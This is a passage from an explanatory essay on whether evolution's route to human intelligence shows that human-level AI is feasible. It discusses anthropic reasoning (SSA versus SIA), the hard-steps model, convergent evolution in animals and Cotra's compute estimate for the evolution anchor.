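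So at least one kind of learner can feasibly learn human behaviour. The theorem could still be defended by arguing that the child's genes supply the right biases and that finding those genes was the intractable part. That may be true, but it moves the difficulty from inner learning to the outer search, and the theorem is about learning from examples of behaviour.

Guerzhoy's dilemma can be avoided without P = NP or extraordinary luck, because evolution never had to solve the intractable problem. Dr. Ingenia has to match behaviour that somebody else has fixed in advance, whereas evolution had no such target. If you shuffle a pack of cards, you are certain to get one of about 8 × 10^67 orders, but you have no realistic hope of matching the order of a second pack that you can't see. Evolution's task was somewhere between these two in difficulty. Most possible animals are not intelligent, but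 any of a great many intelligent ones might have done, though nobody knows how many.

Engineers who want human-level intelligence have some of the same freedom. AlphaZero could win at chess without choosing the moves a person would choose. Similarly, a machine could match all of people's abilities without behaving much like them.

### Whether evolution's own problem was intractable

The 2024 paper barely touches on evolution, but Rich and colleagues had considered it four years earlier. They challenged theories in which natural selection makes thinking easy by equipping the mind with simple rules of thumb or specialised modules. Such a mind needs little computation, but they proved that finding one that acts well enough, on average, across a given range of situations is NP-hard. These theories therefore shift the hard computation from thinking to evolution.

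By contrast, a mind that considers every possible action and picks the best is easy to find, in Rich and colleagues' formal sense, because a short program can describe it, but it would be far too slow to run. They also reject the idea that evolution escapes these limits because it is random and has no goal. They hold that randomised search, which includes mutation and selection, is subject to the same limits as other computation.

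Rich and colleagues admit that they can only speculate about how people evolved despite this difficulty. They think it more plausible that evolution prepared minds to configure their own ways of choosing what to do than that it configured them entirely itself. They also suggest that the world must be "friendly", in that it tends to present tasks that can be solved. This means they no longer assume the worst case. If the problems that evolution faced were easier than the general problem, the ones that engineers face may be easier too, and NP-hardness doesn't tell us by how much.

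### What worst-case results say about cost

An intractability result describes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the problem, not how many steps a problem of a particular size takes. For a problem of size n = 10,000, a method that needs n^10 steps would take 10^40, a tenth of Cotra's figure for evolution, but it counts as efficient, while a method that needs 2^(n/1000) steps would take about a thousand and counts as inefficient. Turning the Ingenia theorem into an estimate in FLOP would require knowing how large n is for real human situations and how steeply the number of steps rises for real human data, neither of which the theorem specifies.

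The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and argues that complexity theory has no practical bearing on the limits of AI or of people. It describes the theory's results as mainly about deterministic methods that solve every case of a problem. But the Ingenia theorem also covers methods that use randomness and usually fail. If the standard assumptions hold, it rules out a universal learner, one that can efficiently learn every pattern that a short, fast program could produce. Any learner that succeeds on human behaviour must therefore have biases that suit that behaviour.

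Van Rooij and colleagues argue against people who call human-level AI inevitable. They point out that anyone who says a search is bound to succeed needs a feasible procedure that provably finds the target. Nobody has one for human-level AI. But engineers often manage without such a guarantee. Finding the best possible weights for a neural network is NP-hard in general, yet gradient descent trains very large networks because it only has to find weights that work well enough on the data at hand.

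## Whether our own existence hides how lucky evolution was

Evolution may have produced human intelligence because the problem was easier than the worst case, as Rich and colleagues suggest, or because it was extraordinarily lucky. We usually have good reason to reject explanations that need extraordinary luck. If a stranger opens a combination safe on her first try, she probably knew the combination. But we were certain to find that evolution on Earth had succeeded, however unlikely that was, because if it had failed, nobody would be here to notice.

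An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because only those who exist can observe the evidence. *Observer selection effects*, from Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), gives our own ancestry as an example. Every person alive has an unbroken chain of ancestors going back to the earliest microbes. About 99.9 percent of all species have died out, and our ancestors survived at least five mass extinctions. This doesn't show that our lineage is unusually hard to kill, because anyone who examines their own ancestry must come from a lineage that survived.

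Shulman and Bostrom raise the same problem for intelligence. Every civilisation that studies its past will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, whether this happens on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000. We would therefore observe that we evolved in either case.

The objection depends on the size of the universe. The observable universe contains perhaps 10^24 planets, which is enough to produce civilisations if the chance per planet is one in 10^20. If the chance were one in 10^1000, the observable universe would almost certainly contain no civilisations, so if nothing existed beyond it, our existence would be strong evidence against such a small chance. Bostrom and Ćirković, in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption*, reason this way about an imaginary physical theory on which observers had only one chance in 10^30 of existing. But they also say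 that most cosmologists probably think the universe is infinite, in which case even a chance of one in 10^1000 is enough to produce civilisations somewhere.

### Two rules for reasoning from your own existence

Philosophers disagree about what you can infer from the fact that you exist. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules for this inference using a thought experiment they call God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in separate rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Everyone is told how this works, but nobody can see or talk to anyone else. You see that your room number is ten or lower. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

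The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that you should reason as if you were a random member of the observers in your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. Here the class is everyone God created. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in one of the first ten rooms. If it landed tails, the chance was ten in a thousand, or 1 percent. So after you see the number, the probability of heads is

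(½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 1/100) = 100/101.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) is the rule that, given that you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers like you exist. Shulman and Bostrom add it to SSA. To apply the two together, you multiply the ordinary probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers who would be in exactly your situation, then rescale the results to add up to one. Before you see the room number, a thousand people would be in your situation after tails and ten after heads, so tails is a hundred times as likely as heads. Once you know that you are in one of the first ten rooms, ten people would be in your situation either way, so heads and tails are equally likely.

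| Rule | Before seeing the room number | After finding it is between 1 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Even odds | Heads, 100 to 1 |
| SIA | Tails, 100 to 1 | Even odds |

Suppose a universe has 10^12 living planets, and two hypotheses about evolution seem equally likely at first. If intelligence is easy to evolve, it develops on one living planet in ten, giving 10^11 civilisations. If it is hard, it develops on one in a million, giving 10^6. Under SSA, with evolved intelligent beings as the reference class, the odds stay even, because every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, the easy hypothesis becomes 100,000 times as likely as the hard one, because it implies 100,000 times as many civilisations.

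### Why SIA favours easy evolution

If evolution produces intelligence only once in 10^1000 tries under the hard hypothesis, SIA favours easy evolution by a factor of 10^1000, and no ordinary evidence could outweigh that. In Shulman and Bostrom's example, biological evidence favours the hard hypothesis by a trillion trillion to one, but someone who accepts SIA should still be happy to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not that hard to evolve.

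However, under SIA, only observers who see what we see count, and we see that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear on our planet. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, there would be more civilisations, but fewer that arrived as late as ours. SIA therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years to evolve and appears on many, but not all, planets with life.

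We also see no sign of other intelligent life. If it were common, some of it might have colonised Earth before people evolved, or made itself visible in the sky. Whatever barriers prevented this are called the Great Filter. SIA makes it more likely that these barriers come after the evolution of intelligence, because then there can be many young civilisations like ours. Perhaps travel between the stars is impossible, or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first. Suppose you think there is a 0.1 percent chance that the barriers come late and a 99.9 percent chance that intelligence rarely evolves. If late barriers allow 100,000 times as many civilisations like ours, SIA raises the probability of late barriers to about 99 percent.

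Shulman and Bostrom credit the researcher Katja Grace with noticing that this has an awkward consequence for AI. A very capable AI might be able to travel between stars even if people could not. If late barriers explain why we see no alien civilizations, that is a reason to doubt that anyone can build such an AI. The same rule that makes intelligence look easy to evolve would then make the most advanced AI look less feasible.

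Shulman and Bostrom think the simulation argument may make this point irrelevant. If simulated people can be conscious, an advanced civilisation could create far more people with our experiences than ever evolved naturally. SIA would then turn even a small initial probability that we live in a simulation into near certainty. The number of people like us would depend mainly on how much of the universe's resources civilisations used for computing. Once there were enough civilisations to claim nearly all those resources, more civilisations would add few people like us. Intelligence could therefore be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system, but not so rare that most resources went unclaimed. SIA would also directly support the view that AI is feasible, because advanced AI would make it easier to run enormous simulations.

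### Whether so strong a conclusion is reasonable

Bostrom and Ćirković reject SIA because it leads to what they regard as absurd confidence. They imagine physicists in the year 2200 who have two equally good theories of the universe. Both theories describe a universe of the same size, with vast numbers of civilisations too far apart to see one another, but in one theory observers are a trillion times more densely packed. An easy experiment would settle which theory is right, but a philosopher who accepts SIA says it is unnecessary, since the denser theory is a trillion times more likely. He bets the physicists ten thousand dollars against their one thousand, and loses when the experiment favours the other theory. The experiment had a one-in-a-million chance of giving a misleading result, which lowers his odds for the denser theory only from a trillion to one to about a million to one, so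 he makes the same bet on a second experiment.

The philosopher is in nearly the same position as someone who uses SIA to conclude that intelligence evolves easily. The easy and hard hypotheses also describe universes of the same size with different numbers of observers. The physicist Ken Olum, who defends SIA, suggested that a theory might deserve a lower starting probability in proportion to the size of the universe it describes, which would cancel the advantage SIA gives to theories with larger populations. But Bostrom and Ćirković point out that this adjustment makes no difference when the two universes are the same size.

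SSA can produce the same kind of overconfidence. In *Another presumptuous philosopher* (2022), the mathematician Olle Häggström argues that a slightly changed version of the thought experiment counts equally against SSA. The second half of the coin toss suggests how. Suppose two theories agree about how many civilisations live under a single sun, but one of them adds a trillion times as many that live under two. If all these observers belong to our reference class, SSA favours the theory without the extra civilisations by about a trillion to one once we see one sun. A philosopher who accepts SSA could be just as dismissive of the physicists' experiment.

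So we can't settle on SSA just because the philosopher's bets are absurd. But their absurdity is a reason not to rest a prediction about AI on SIA alone. SIA supports easy evolution almost regardless of what we know about brains, animals or fossils, and Shulman and Bostrom accept that some people will object to drawing such strong empirical conclusions this way.

### Why SSA leaves the question to biology

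Under SSA, if intelligence requires a particular development, every civilisation will find that development in its past, even if it was extremely unlikely. This could be true of the origin of life, complex cells or nervous systems, and even of the layout of the Solar System. Developments that intelligence doesn't require are better evidence of how likely they were. Shulman and Bostrom's example is echolocation, the ability of bats and dolphins to find their way by sound. Suppose we initially consider two hypotheses equally likely: that echolocation exists on 1 percent of planets with observers like us, and that it exists on all of them. Since people would have evolved without it, finding it on Earth makes the second hypothesis a hundred times more likely than the first.

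Biologists can look for similar evidence about intelligence in clever animals outside our own line of descent. The timing of the main steps within our line may also help, because we could still have existed if those steps had happened somewhat earlier or later.

These conclusions depend on who belongs to the reference class. Suppose it includes every animal with a nervous system. Nearly all its members are then creatures like insects, whether human-level intelligence evolves easily or not. If living planets have about the same number of animals either way, the share of the class with human-level intelligence is 100,000 times larger when one planet in ten develops it than when one in a million does. Finding yourself in that share would favour easy evolution by 100,000 to one, exactly as SIA does. A narrower class can also change the answer. In the coin toss, if your class includes only people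 who have discovered that they are in the first ten rooms, SSA leaves the odds even.

One reason to leave insects out is that an insect can't ask how likely its own evolution was. But SSA has no rule for choosing the reference class. Bostrom and Ćirković favour a more developed theory in which the class can depend partly on what an observer knows at the time. Under SIA the choice makes no difference. Widening the class adds observers, which counts in a hypothesis's favour, but it also makes people in our situation a smaller share of them, and the two effects cancel exactly.

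Shulman and Bostrom conclude that selection effects "do not cripple" the evolutionary argument, which gets strong support under SIA and perhaps moderate support under SSA. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, repeats this conclusion and treats their paper as showing that even widely cited arguments for the feasibility of AI need careful examination. The support under SSA depends entirely on the strength of the biological evidence.

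### Multiplying the bill by the failures

Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP covers only the successful attempt on Earth. In the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, the researcher Ege Erdil points out that if Earth was lucky, the estimate has to be multiplied by the average number of planets needed for one success before it can serve as an upper limit.

Suppose that human intelligence required two improbable developments, one after the other, and that each had about a one in a thousand chance of happening during the habitable life of a planet. Both would happen, in the right order, on about one planet in two million. If every planet used as much computation as Earth, someone who simulated planets until one succeeded could expect to use

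2 × 10^6 planets × 10^41 FLOP per planet = 2 × 10^47 FLOP.

Nearly all of this would go to failed attempts. Erdil adds that in an infinite universe, the number of planets it took to produce our one success could be arbitrarily large, so our existence doesn't limit the size of the correction.

The AI researcher John Schulman (not the Shulman of Shulman and Bostrom) objected to this multiplication, commenting that running many independent computations and keeping the best is much less useful than running a single computation for their combined length. When a simulated planet fails, any progress on it is lost. A simulated planet that could stay habitable indefinitely would take about a thousand lifetimes to reach the first development, keep it, and take about another thousand to reach the second. The total would be 2,000 lifetimes, or 2 × 10^44 FLOP, a thousand times less than for the separate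 planets.

Erdil combined this point with a model by the economist Robin Hanson. In Hanson's median scenario, a civilisation that expands through space arises about once per 10^20 planets, after about six hard steps. A hard step is an evolutionary transition whose expected waiting time exceeds the habitable life of the planet. Simulating 10^20 planets would raise the compute required from 10^41 to 10^61 FLOP. But the chance of completing n hard steps in a short time t is proportional to t^n, so with six steps, simulating one planet for ten times longer makes success a million times more likely. Offsetting odds of one in 10^20 therefore takes a run only about 10^(20/6), or roughly 2,000, times longer, which again requires about 2 × 10^44 FLOP.

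Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, report Erdil's conclusion that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which gives a total of 10^41 to 10^47 FLOP. They warn that this range depends heavily on Hanson's model. It also depends on the steps being about equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all of the improbability, a long run saves almost no computation, because that step takes about as long to occur in one run as it does across all the separate planets combined. Six orders of magnitude is therefore a reasonable estimate for one kind of luck, but not a general limit.

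One commenter on Erdil's post asked whether evolution might just as easily have been unlucky, in which case the possibilities of good and bad luck would roughly cancel. Erdil replied that this is hard to believe because we see no sign of alien civilizations, and if the whole Great Filter is behind us, evolution must have been lucky at some point.

The size of the correction also depends on when the luck occurred. Cotra's figure counts the activity of nervous systems, so a planet on which life never began adds nothing to it. If the origin of life was the only improbable event, engineers who start with artificial neurons don't need to raise the 10^41 figure, but they may need to raise it enormously if the change from apes to humans was just as improbable. Erdil thought the timing of human evolution made that unlikely. If all the abilities that matter appeared within the last ten million years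 and Hanson's model is right, no correction is necessary.

Even a large correction would mostly affect the late end of a forecast. Cotra's forecast gave the evolution anchor only 10 percent of the weight. Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026) describes its central date, in the 2050s, as no longer plausible, and puts most current estimates between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

### Whether engineers would need the same luck

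All of these calculations assume that engineers repeat what evolution did. If the lucky event was the origin of complex cells, engineers can skip it, because computers don't need cells. Shulman and Bostrom also think it unlikely that favourable geology or an absence of meteor impacts corresponds to a serious problem in AI design. They are less sure about neurons, since nervous systems evolved only once. Computer models of single neurons have been impressively accurate, but they could be missing some subtle feature that matters.

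Evolution might also have needed luck to get from simple brains to ours, for one of two reasons. Perhaps very few possible designs produce human-level intelligence, in which case engineers would have the same difficulty unless they had a much better way of searching. Or perhaps there are plenty of good designs, but animals can hardly ever reach them by small steps. A bigger brain uses more food and takes longer to mature, and at every stage it has to make up for this in surviving offspring. If brains somewhat larger than an ape's usually failed to do so, natural selection would rarely get past that point. Engineers might still get past it, because a company can keep working on an unprofitable design for years.

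Evolution can also get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the first kind of nervous system to appear on a planet might fill every ecological niche and leave no room for a better kind. If most first nervous systems can't develop into human-level intelligence, Earth was lucky to get one that could. They think engineers could conceivably reach similar dead ends, but people are better than evolution at abandoning an approach and trying another.

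Engineers can also study the result of evolution's luck. If someone guesses a safe's combination and writes it down, the next person doesn't need to guess. The clearest case is brain emulation, which copies a design that evolution has already found. Chalmers, replying to Shulman and Bostrom, said he was fairly sympathetic to SIA, but he thought the doubts about luck and about the complexity of evolution were serious enough that the evolutionary argument should be secondary and the case for human-level AI should rest mainly on emulation.

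## What the history of life says about how hard intelligence was to evolve

Humans could have evolved in a world without echolocation or intelligent crows. So when an ability such as tool use evolves in lineages that don't lead to us, the selection effect can't explain it, and we can treat it as ordinary evidence that evolution reaches that ability without extraordinary luck. Biologists call the independent evolution of the same trait in separate lineages convergent evolution.

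This evidence matters most to people who accept SSA without SIA. Shulman and Bostrom treat the probability that intelligence is hard to evolve as the sum of the probabilities of each way it could be hard. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that intelligence is easy to evolve, and a 10 percent chance for each of five stages that it is the one great barrier. If other animals have independently passed two of those stages, you can rule those two out. The probability that intelligence is easy to evolve then rises to 50/80, or 62.5 percent, and the probability for each of the three remaining stages rises from 10 to 12.5 percent.

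### Clever animals on other branches

The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Earthworms are descended from it too, but octopuses have more nervous tissue for their body size than fish or reptiles do, and they have good memories, communicate visually and use tools.

The line leading to crows and ravens split from ours about 300 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom describe a crow named Betty who, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to pull a bucket of food out of a vertical tube. Wild crows make tools from sticks and leaves, pass on how to use them, and deceive other birds to protect their food stores. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number, and pass the mirror test of whether an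 animal recognises its own reflection.

Evolution got from a worm's nervous system to complex learning and tool use several times. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) cites a comparative survey that found no higher mental ability in humans that lacks a precursor in another species. But a precursor can fall far short of the human ability.

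### How birds and mammals came to have similar circuits

Two species might behave similarly because they inherited the same brain circuits from a common ancestor, in which case those circuits had to evolve only once. Two 2025 studies in *Science* examined this possibility for birds and mammals, whose last common ancestor lived about 320 million years ago (Zaremba, 2025, *Development and Evolution of pallial cell types and structures in amniotes*). Both studies concern the pallium, the upper part of the forebrain, which supports learning and problem-solving. Much of it forms layers in mammals and clusters in birds.

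Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, compared sensory circuits in chicks, geckos and mice. They determined when each kind of neuron forms in the embryo, measured gene activity in individual cells, and mapped that activity across the tissue. Neurons with matching places in the circuit formed at different times and in different brain regions, depending on the species. The team concluded that the circuits probably evolved by convergence. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), co-author Marco Grillo compares them to the wings of birds and bats, which work alike but develop from the embryo in very different ways. BCAM, the Basque mathematics institute that contributed a mathematical model of the circuits, reports that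 bird and mammal brains evolved towards similar functional constraints despite developing differently.

The other study, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared cell types from chickens, mice and reptiles. Birds share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quieten other neurons, with mice and reptiles. Excitatory neurons, which activate others, are similar across species in the regions around the hippocampus but have diverged elsewhere in the pallium.

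These results make it less likely that such a sensory circuit depends on a single improbable developmental pathway. But processing sights and sounds is only a small part of intelligence, and both lineages started with a pallium and a shared set of inhibitory neurons. Researchers also still disagree about how the parts of the pallium correspond across vertebrates, as *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* explains.

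### What convergence leaves open

Eyes show how separate lineages can depend on the same early luck. They evolved many times, with very different anatomy in people, octopuses and flies, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share some regulatory genes that the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the wormlike ancestor of people and octopuses might likewise have had some obscure mechanism that made intelligence possible later. If that mechanism was extraordinarily improbable, octopuses and crows shared our luck in inheriting it, so their intelligence doesn't show that intelligence was easy to evolve. The same would be true if the improbable step was the evolution of the first neurons.

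The brains of clever animals may also be hard to improve beyond a certain point. A chess program can beat every human player and still be a poor starting point for a program that holds a conversation. If octopus brains are similarly limited, how easily they evolved is little evidence of how hard it was for human-level intelligence to evolve.

No other species has reached human-level intelligence. The biologist Ernst Mayr thought this showed how improbable it was, since only one of perhaps 50 billion species had evolved it. But the first species to do so may prevent others from following. People have spread across the planet and caused mass extinctions, and every other human species has died out, although researchers still debate whether our ancestors drove the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first technological species usually prevents others from evolving, nearly every civilisation will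 be alone on its planet, even if intelligence evolves easily.

The lack of a second human-level species is therefore weak evidence that the last stage was hard, and convergence can't show that it was easy. The dates of the main steps in our evolution provide a separate test.

### Carter's argument from our late arrival

The physicist Brandon Carter pointed out in 1983 that the time intelligence took to evolve on Earth is within a factor of about two of the time the planet stays habitable. The match is odd because the pace of evolution and the lifetime of the Sun depend on unrelated processes.

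Let t̄ be the time that evolution would typically need to produce a scientific civilisation on a planet like ours, if the planet stayed habitable indefinitely. We cannot calculate t̄, which could be anything from millions of years to many trillions of trillions. It would be a coincidence if t̄ were close to the habitable lifetime of the Earth, so it is probably much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect intelligence to have appeared early in the Earth's history, but it didn't. Carter concluded that t̄ is probably much longer. Most Earth-like planets would then never produce intelligence, and observers would exist only on the exceptions, where it appeared before the planet became uninhabitable.

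Carter supposed that intelligence took so long to evolve because it required a few hard steps. He assumed that life on Earth could last as long as the Sun burned steadily, about 10 billion years, and inferred only one or two such steps. In later climate models, complex life lasts only about another billion years, so we arrived nearer the end of the habitable period than he assumed, and there could have been more hard steps.

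### Hanson's locks

Hanson illustrated the effect of a deadline with five locks that someone has to pick by trial and error. The locks take an average of 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours to pick. With no deadline, you could easily tell the locks apart by how long each one took.

Now suppose that many people try, each has only one hour for all five locks, and you hear only about those who succeed. In Hanson's example of a success, the times in order of length are 0.005, 0.087, 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. The two easy locks took roughly their usual times, but the three hard ones all took similar times. Anyone who would have needed 10 hours for one lock ran out of time, so you don't hear about them. Even if a lock took a million years on average, the people who succeeded would open it in 0.2 or 0.3 hours on average. You can't tell from the times how hard a hard step was, but you can learn something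 about how many there were.

To see why, suppose that evolution has to complete n hard steps in order, and that step i has a small constant chance λᵢ per year of happening once the previous step is complete. Because the steps are hard, the chance that any of them happens in a given year barely changes over the period we care about. The chance of completing all n by time t is then approximately

λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λₙ × tⁿ/n!

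The n! is there because the steps must happen in one particular order out of n! possible orders. The chance of finishing by a later deadline T has the same form, with T in place of t. To find the chance that the steps finish by t, given that they finish by T, we divide the first expression by the second. All the λs and the n! cancel, which leaves

(t/T)ⁿ.

If all n steps are completed by time T, their times are distributed like n points scattered at random between 0 and T, and the formula gives the chance that all of them fall before t. These points divide the period into n + 1 gaps of equal average length, so the average time between the last step and T is T/(n + 1).

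For Earth, t is about 4.5 billion years and T is about 5.6 billion. With seven hard steps, (4.5/5.6)⁷ is about 21.6 percent, close to the 21 percent Hanson calculated.

| Hard steps | Chance of finishing as early as we did | Average time left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2.8 billion years |
| 4 | 42% | 1.1 billion years |
| 7 | 22% | 700 million years |
| 12 | 7% | 430 million years |
| 100 | About 3 in 10 billion | 55 million years |

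With about 1.1 billion years left, four steps is the closest match. Published estimates are similar. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) cites a best fit of four, another estimate of five or six, and an analysis in which up to 12 steps remain within the 95 percent confidence interval. These estimates practically rule out a history that needed hundreds of extraordinary accidents, unless something other than the waiting time explains when humans appeared.

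### How many hard steps came after the first nervous systems

The same model limits how many hard steps are likely to have happened in any one period. Suppose there were seven, and the last was completed recently. The other six should be scattered at random over the previous 4.5 billion years. If nervous systems are about 600 million years old, we should expect an average of 0.8 of those six steps to fall within that time, and the chance that three or more did is about 3 percent. The chance that any of the six falls within the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees is under 1 percent. Shulman and Bostrom infer that there has been at most one hard step since that split.

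The model allows the change from ape to human to have been that one step, but the change would then have happened surprisingly quickly. If the step became possible only once there were apes like our common ancestor with chimpanzees, it had about 1.1 billion years to happen. On planets where such a step succeeds, it's about equally likely to happen at any point in that period, so the chance that it would take 6 million years or less is about half a percent. The coincidence is smaller if large mammals would have died out much sooner than the rest of complex life, or if the step was already possible for much earlier animals. There is no coincidence to explain if the step was easy, because an easy step would be expected to happen quickly.

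The limits are weaker if catastrophes can reverse earlier steps, a possibility that Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022) modelled in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*. If a mass extinction can wipe out complex animals but leave microbes alive, a planet that produces intelligence will usually have completed its most fragile steps in quick succession, before the next disaster. Hard steps then cluster towards the present, and the last 500 million years could include some that nobody has recognised. Shulman and Bostrom had also considered such setbacks, but thought they would make much less difference at plausible rates of catastrophe, because longer periods also give more chances for hard steps to happen.

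### Improbable steps or a slow planet

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence to estimate how improbable these steps were. They assumed that the typical waiting time for each step could be anything from a few minutes to 10^19 years, with every order of magnitude equally likely. On these assumptions alone, there was an 18 percent probability that a planet like Earth had more than a 1 percent chance of completing all four steps. Accounting for the dates and the selection effect lowered that probability to 0.03 percent. They also estimated an 89 percent probability that the chance of completing all four was below one in 10^24, in which case we are probably alone in the observable universe.

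The dates are strong evidence against typical waiting times much shorter than the ones we observe, but they fit a typical wait of a hundred billion years about as well as one of 10^19 years. The estimate of how rare intelligence is therefore depends on the longest typical wait the researchers were willing to consider. To get even odds that an Earth-like planet had more than a 10 percent chance of evolving intelligence, they would have had to cap each typical wait at about 4 billion years, which they thought unreasonably restrictive. Adopting the self-indication assumption (SIA) would also overturn their result.

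Mills and colleagues (Science Advances, February 2025) reject an earlier step in Carter's reasoning. Carter could think of no reason why intelligence would appear late if it was easy to evolve. They suggest it appeared late because the Earth was unfit for animals like us for most of its history. People need at least 53 to 59 percent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere long-term, and oxygen became reliably that abundant only about 400 million years ago, when 91 percent of the planet's history had passed. Complex cells and animals also had to wait for oxygen, though they needed much less.

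Mills and colleagues also question whether the supposed hard steps happened only once. The algae that gave rise to plants acquired the ability to photosynthesize by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and many biologists regarded this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* did something very similar about 100 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had died out a billion years ago, we would probably not know they had existed. In other cases, the first success may have prevented a second. For example, photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which destroyed the conditions in which life had begun.

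This undermines the argument that intelligence must be hard to evolve because it came late, but it doesn't establish that intelligence was easy. Mills and colleagues say they haven't falsified the hard-steps model. The rise of oxygen could also have been improbable, in which case intelligence depended on geological luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues had already tried a version of their model in which two of the steps had to wait for oxygen. This made fast steps more likely, but the model still gave over 60 percent probability to planets having less than a one in a trillion chance of producing intelligence. Much of the remaining disagreement is about how much probability to give enormous waiting times before looking at any dates, and one planet's history can't settle that.

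Mills and colleagues propose testing whether any evolutionary step was hard by looking at the atmospheres of other planets. If none was, oxygen-rich air should be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. A response on Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, argued that no firm conclusion is possible until somebody finds a second, independent origin of life.

We can also combine the two approaches by applying Hanson's formula only to the period when conditions suit animals like us. If that period began 400 million years ago and will last another billion years, the chance of completing n hard steps within it as early as we did is (0.4/1.4)ⁿ, which is 29 percent for one step, 8 percent for two and 2 percent for three. So if Mills and colleagues are right about oxygen, we arrived early in the period that matters, and it is even less likely that the evolution of large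 brains required a series of lucky accidents.

### The steps an engineer still faces

Engineers can skip the origin of life and photosynthesis just as they can skip complex cells. Sexual reproduction speeds up evolution by mixing the genes of two parents, and a programmer can add the same kind of mixing to a genetic algorithm in a few lines of code. That leaves engineers with only intelligence, the last of the four transitions that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues considered. Civilisations could therefore be extremely rare in the universe even if human-level AI is fairly easy to build.

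Judging from convergent evolution, only two stages in the evolution of brains may have needed extraordinary luck: the origin of neurons and the final transition from clever animals to humans.

In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026), Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues reply to Mills and colleagues that two steps, the genetic code and symbolic language, really were hard. A code is useless without something to interpret it, but in living things the code also has to specify the interpreter, so the two must become established together. They argue that language posed a similar problem, and that evolving populations could easily miss the narrow path through either transition. This is a conjecture supported by game theory, and they don't estimate the odds of either transition. Carter originally proposed similar steps, the genetic code and a final breakthrough in the brain.

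If they are right, engineers are in a better position than evolution was. Computers already have codes and machinery to interpret them, and human language already exists, with an enormous written record. Our ancestors had to develop a language and the brains to use it together, while an engineer needs only a learner that can acquire an existing one. However, no other living species has evolved the ability to master a human language.

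## How much computation evolution used, and what the figure bounds

Even if evolution needed little luck to produce human intelligence, it may have needed an enormous amount of trial and error. The figure of 10^41 FLOP, a total for all animal nervous systems, comes from Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). (TAI is transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

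Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so we have to define evolution's total computation before we can estimate it. Cotra defined it with a thought experiment that reruns history, replacing each neuron in every animal with N simple processors that each do one FLOP per second. She estimated that N would have to be between about 1 and 10,000 for roughly human-level intelligence to evolve on a similar timescale.

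### Counting worms

Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first ones to the time when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. She rounded this to 10^16 seconds. For the amount of computation per second she used nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time. The best-studied species has about 7,500 synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another, and she assumed that each worm does about 10^4 FLOP/s. The total is then

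10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s per worm × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP.

The estimate uses worms because the typical nervous system in the history of life probably belonged to something like a worm. Tiny animals have probably always been about as numerous as they are now. Today's seven or eight billion human brains, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, do nearly as much computation as all the nematodes. But before farming there were fewer than ten million people, who did about a thousandth as much, and for most of the period there were no people.

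Nearly all of those worms were on branches that never led to us. Cotra's total covers the whole population of animals, and nobody knows how much of it a rerun of our own evolution could leave out. The total also omits some things that a rerun might need. She mentions the forerunners of true neurons and the DNA of very simple animals, which might take more computation to simulate than their few neurons. She says she didn't investigate these numbers thoroughly, and her probability distribution around 10^41 has a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude.

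### Counting neurons

Eight years earlier, Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar calculation using insects. They assumed that each of the world's 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5. This is a deliberately high estimate, because many small insects have only a few thousand. They then multiplied by ten to cover all other animals, for a total of 10^25 neurons.

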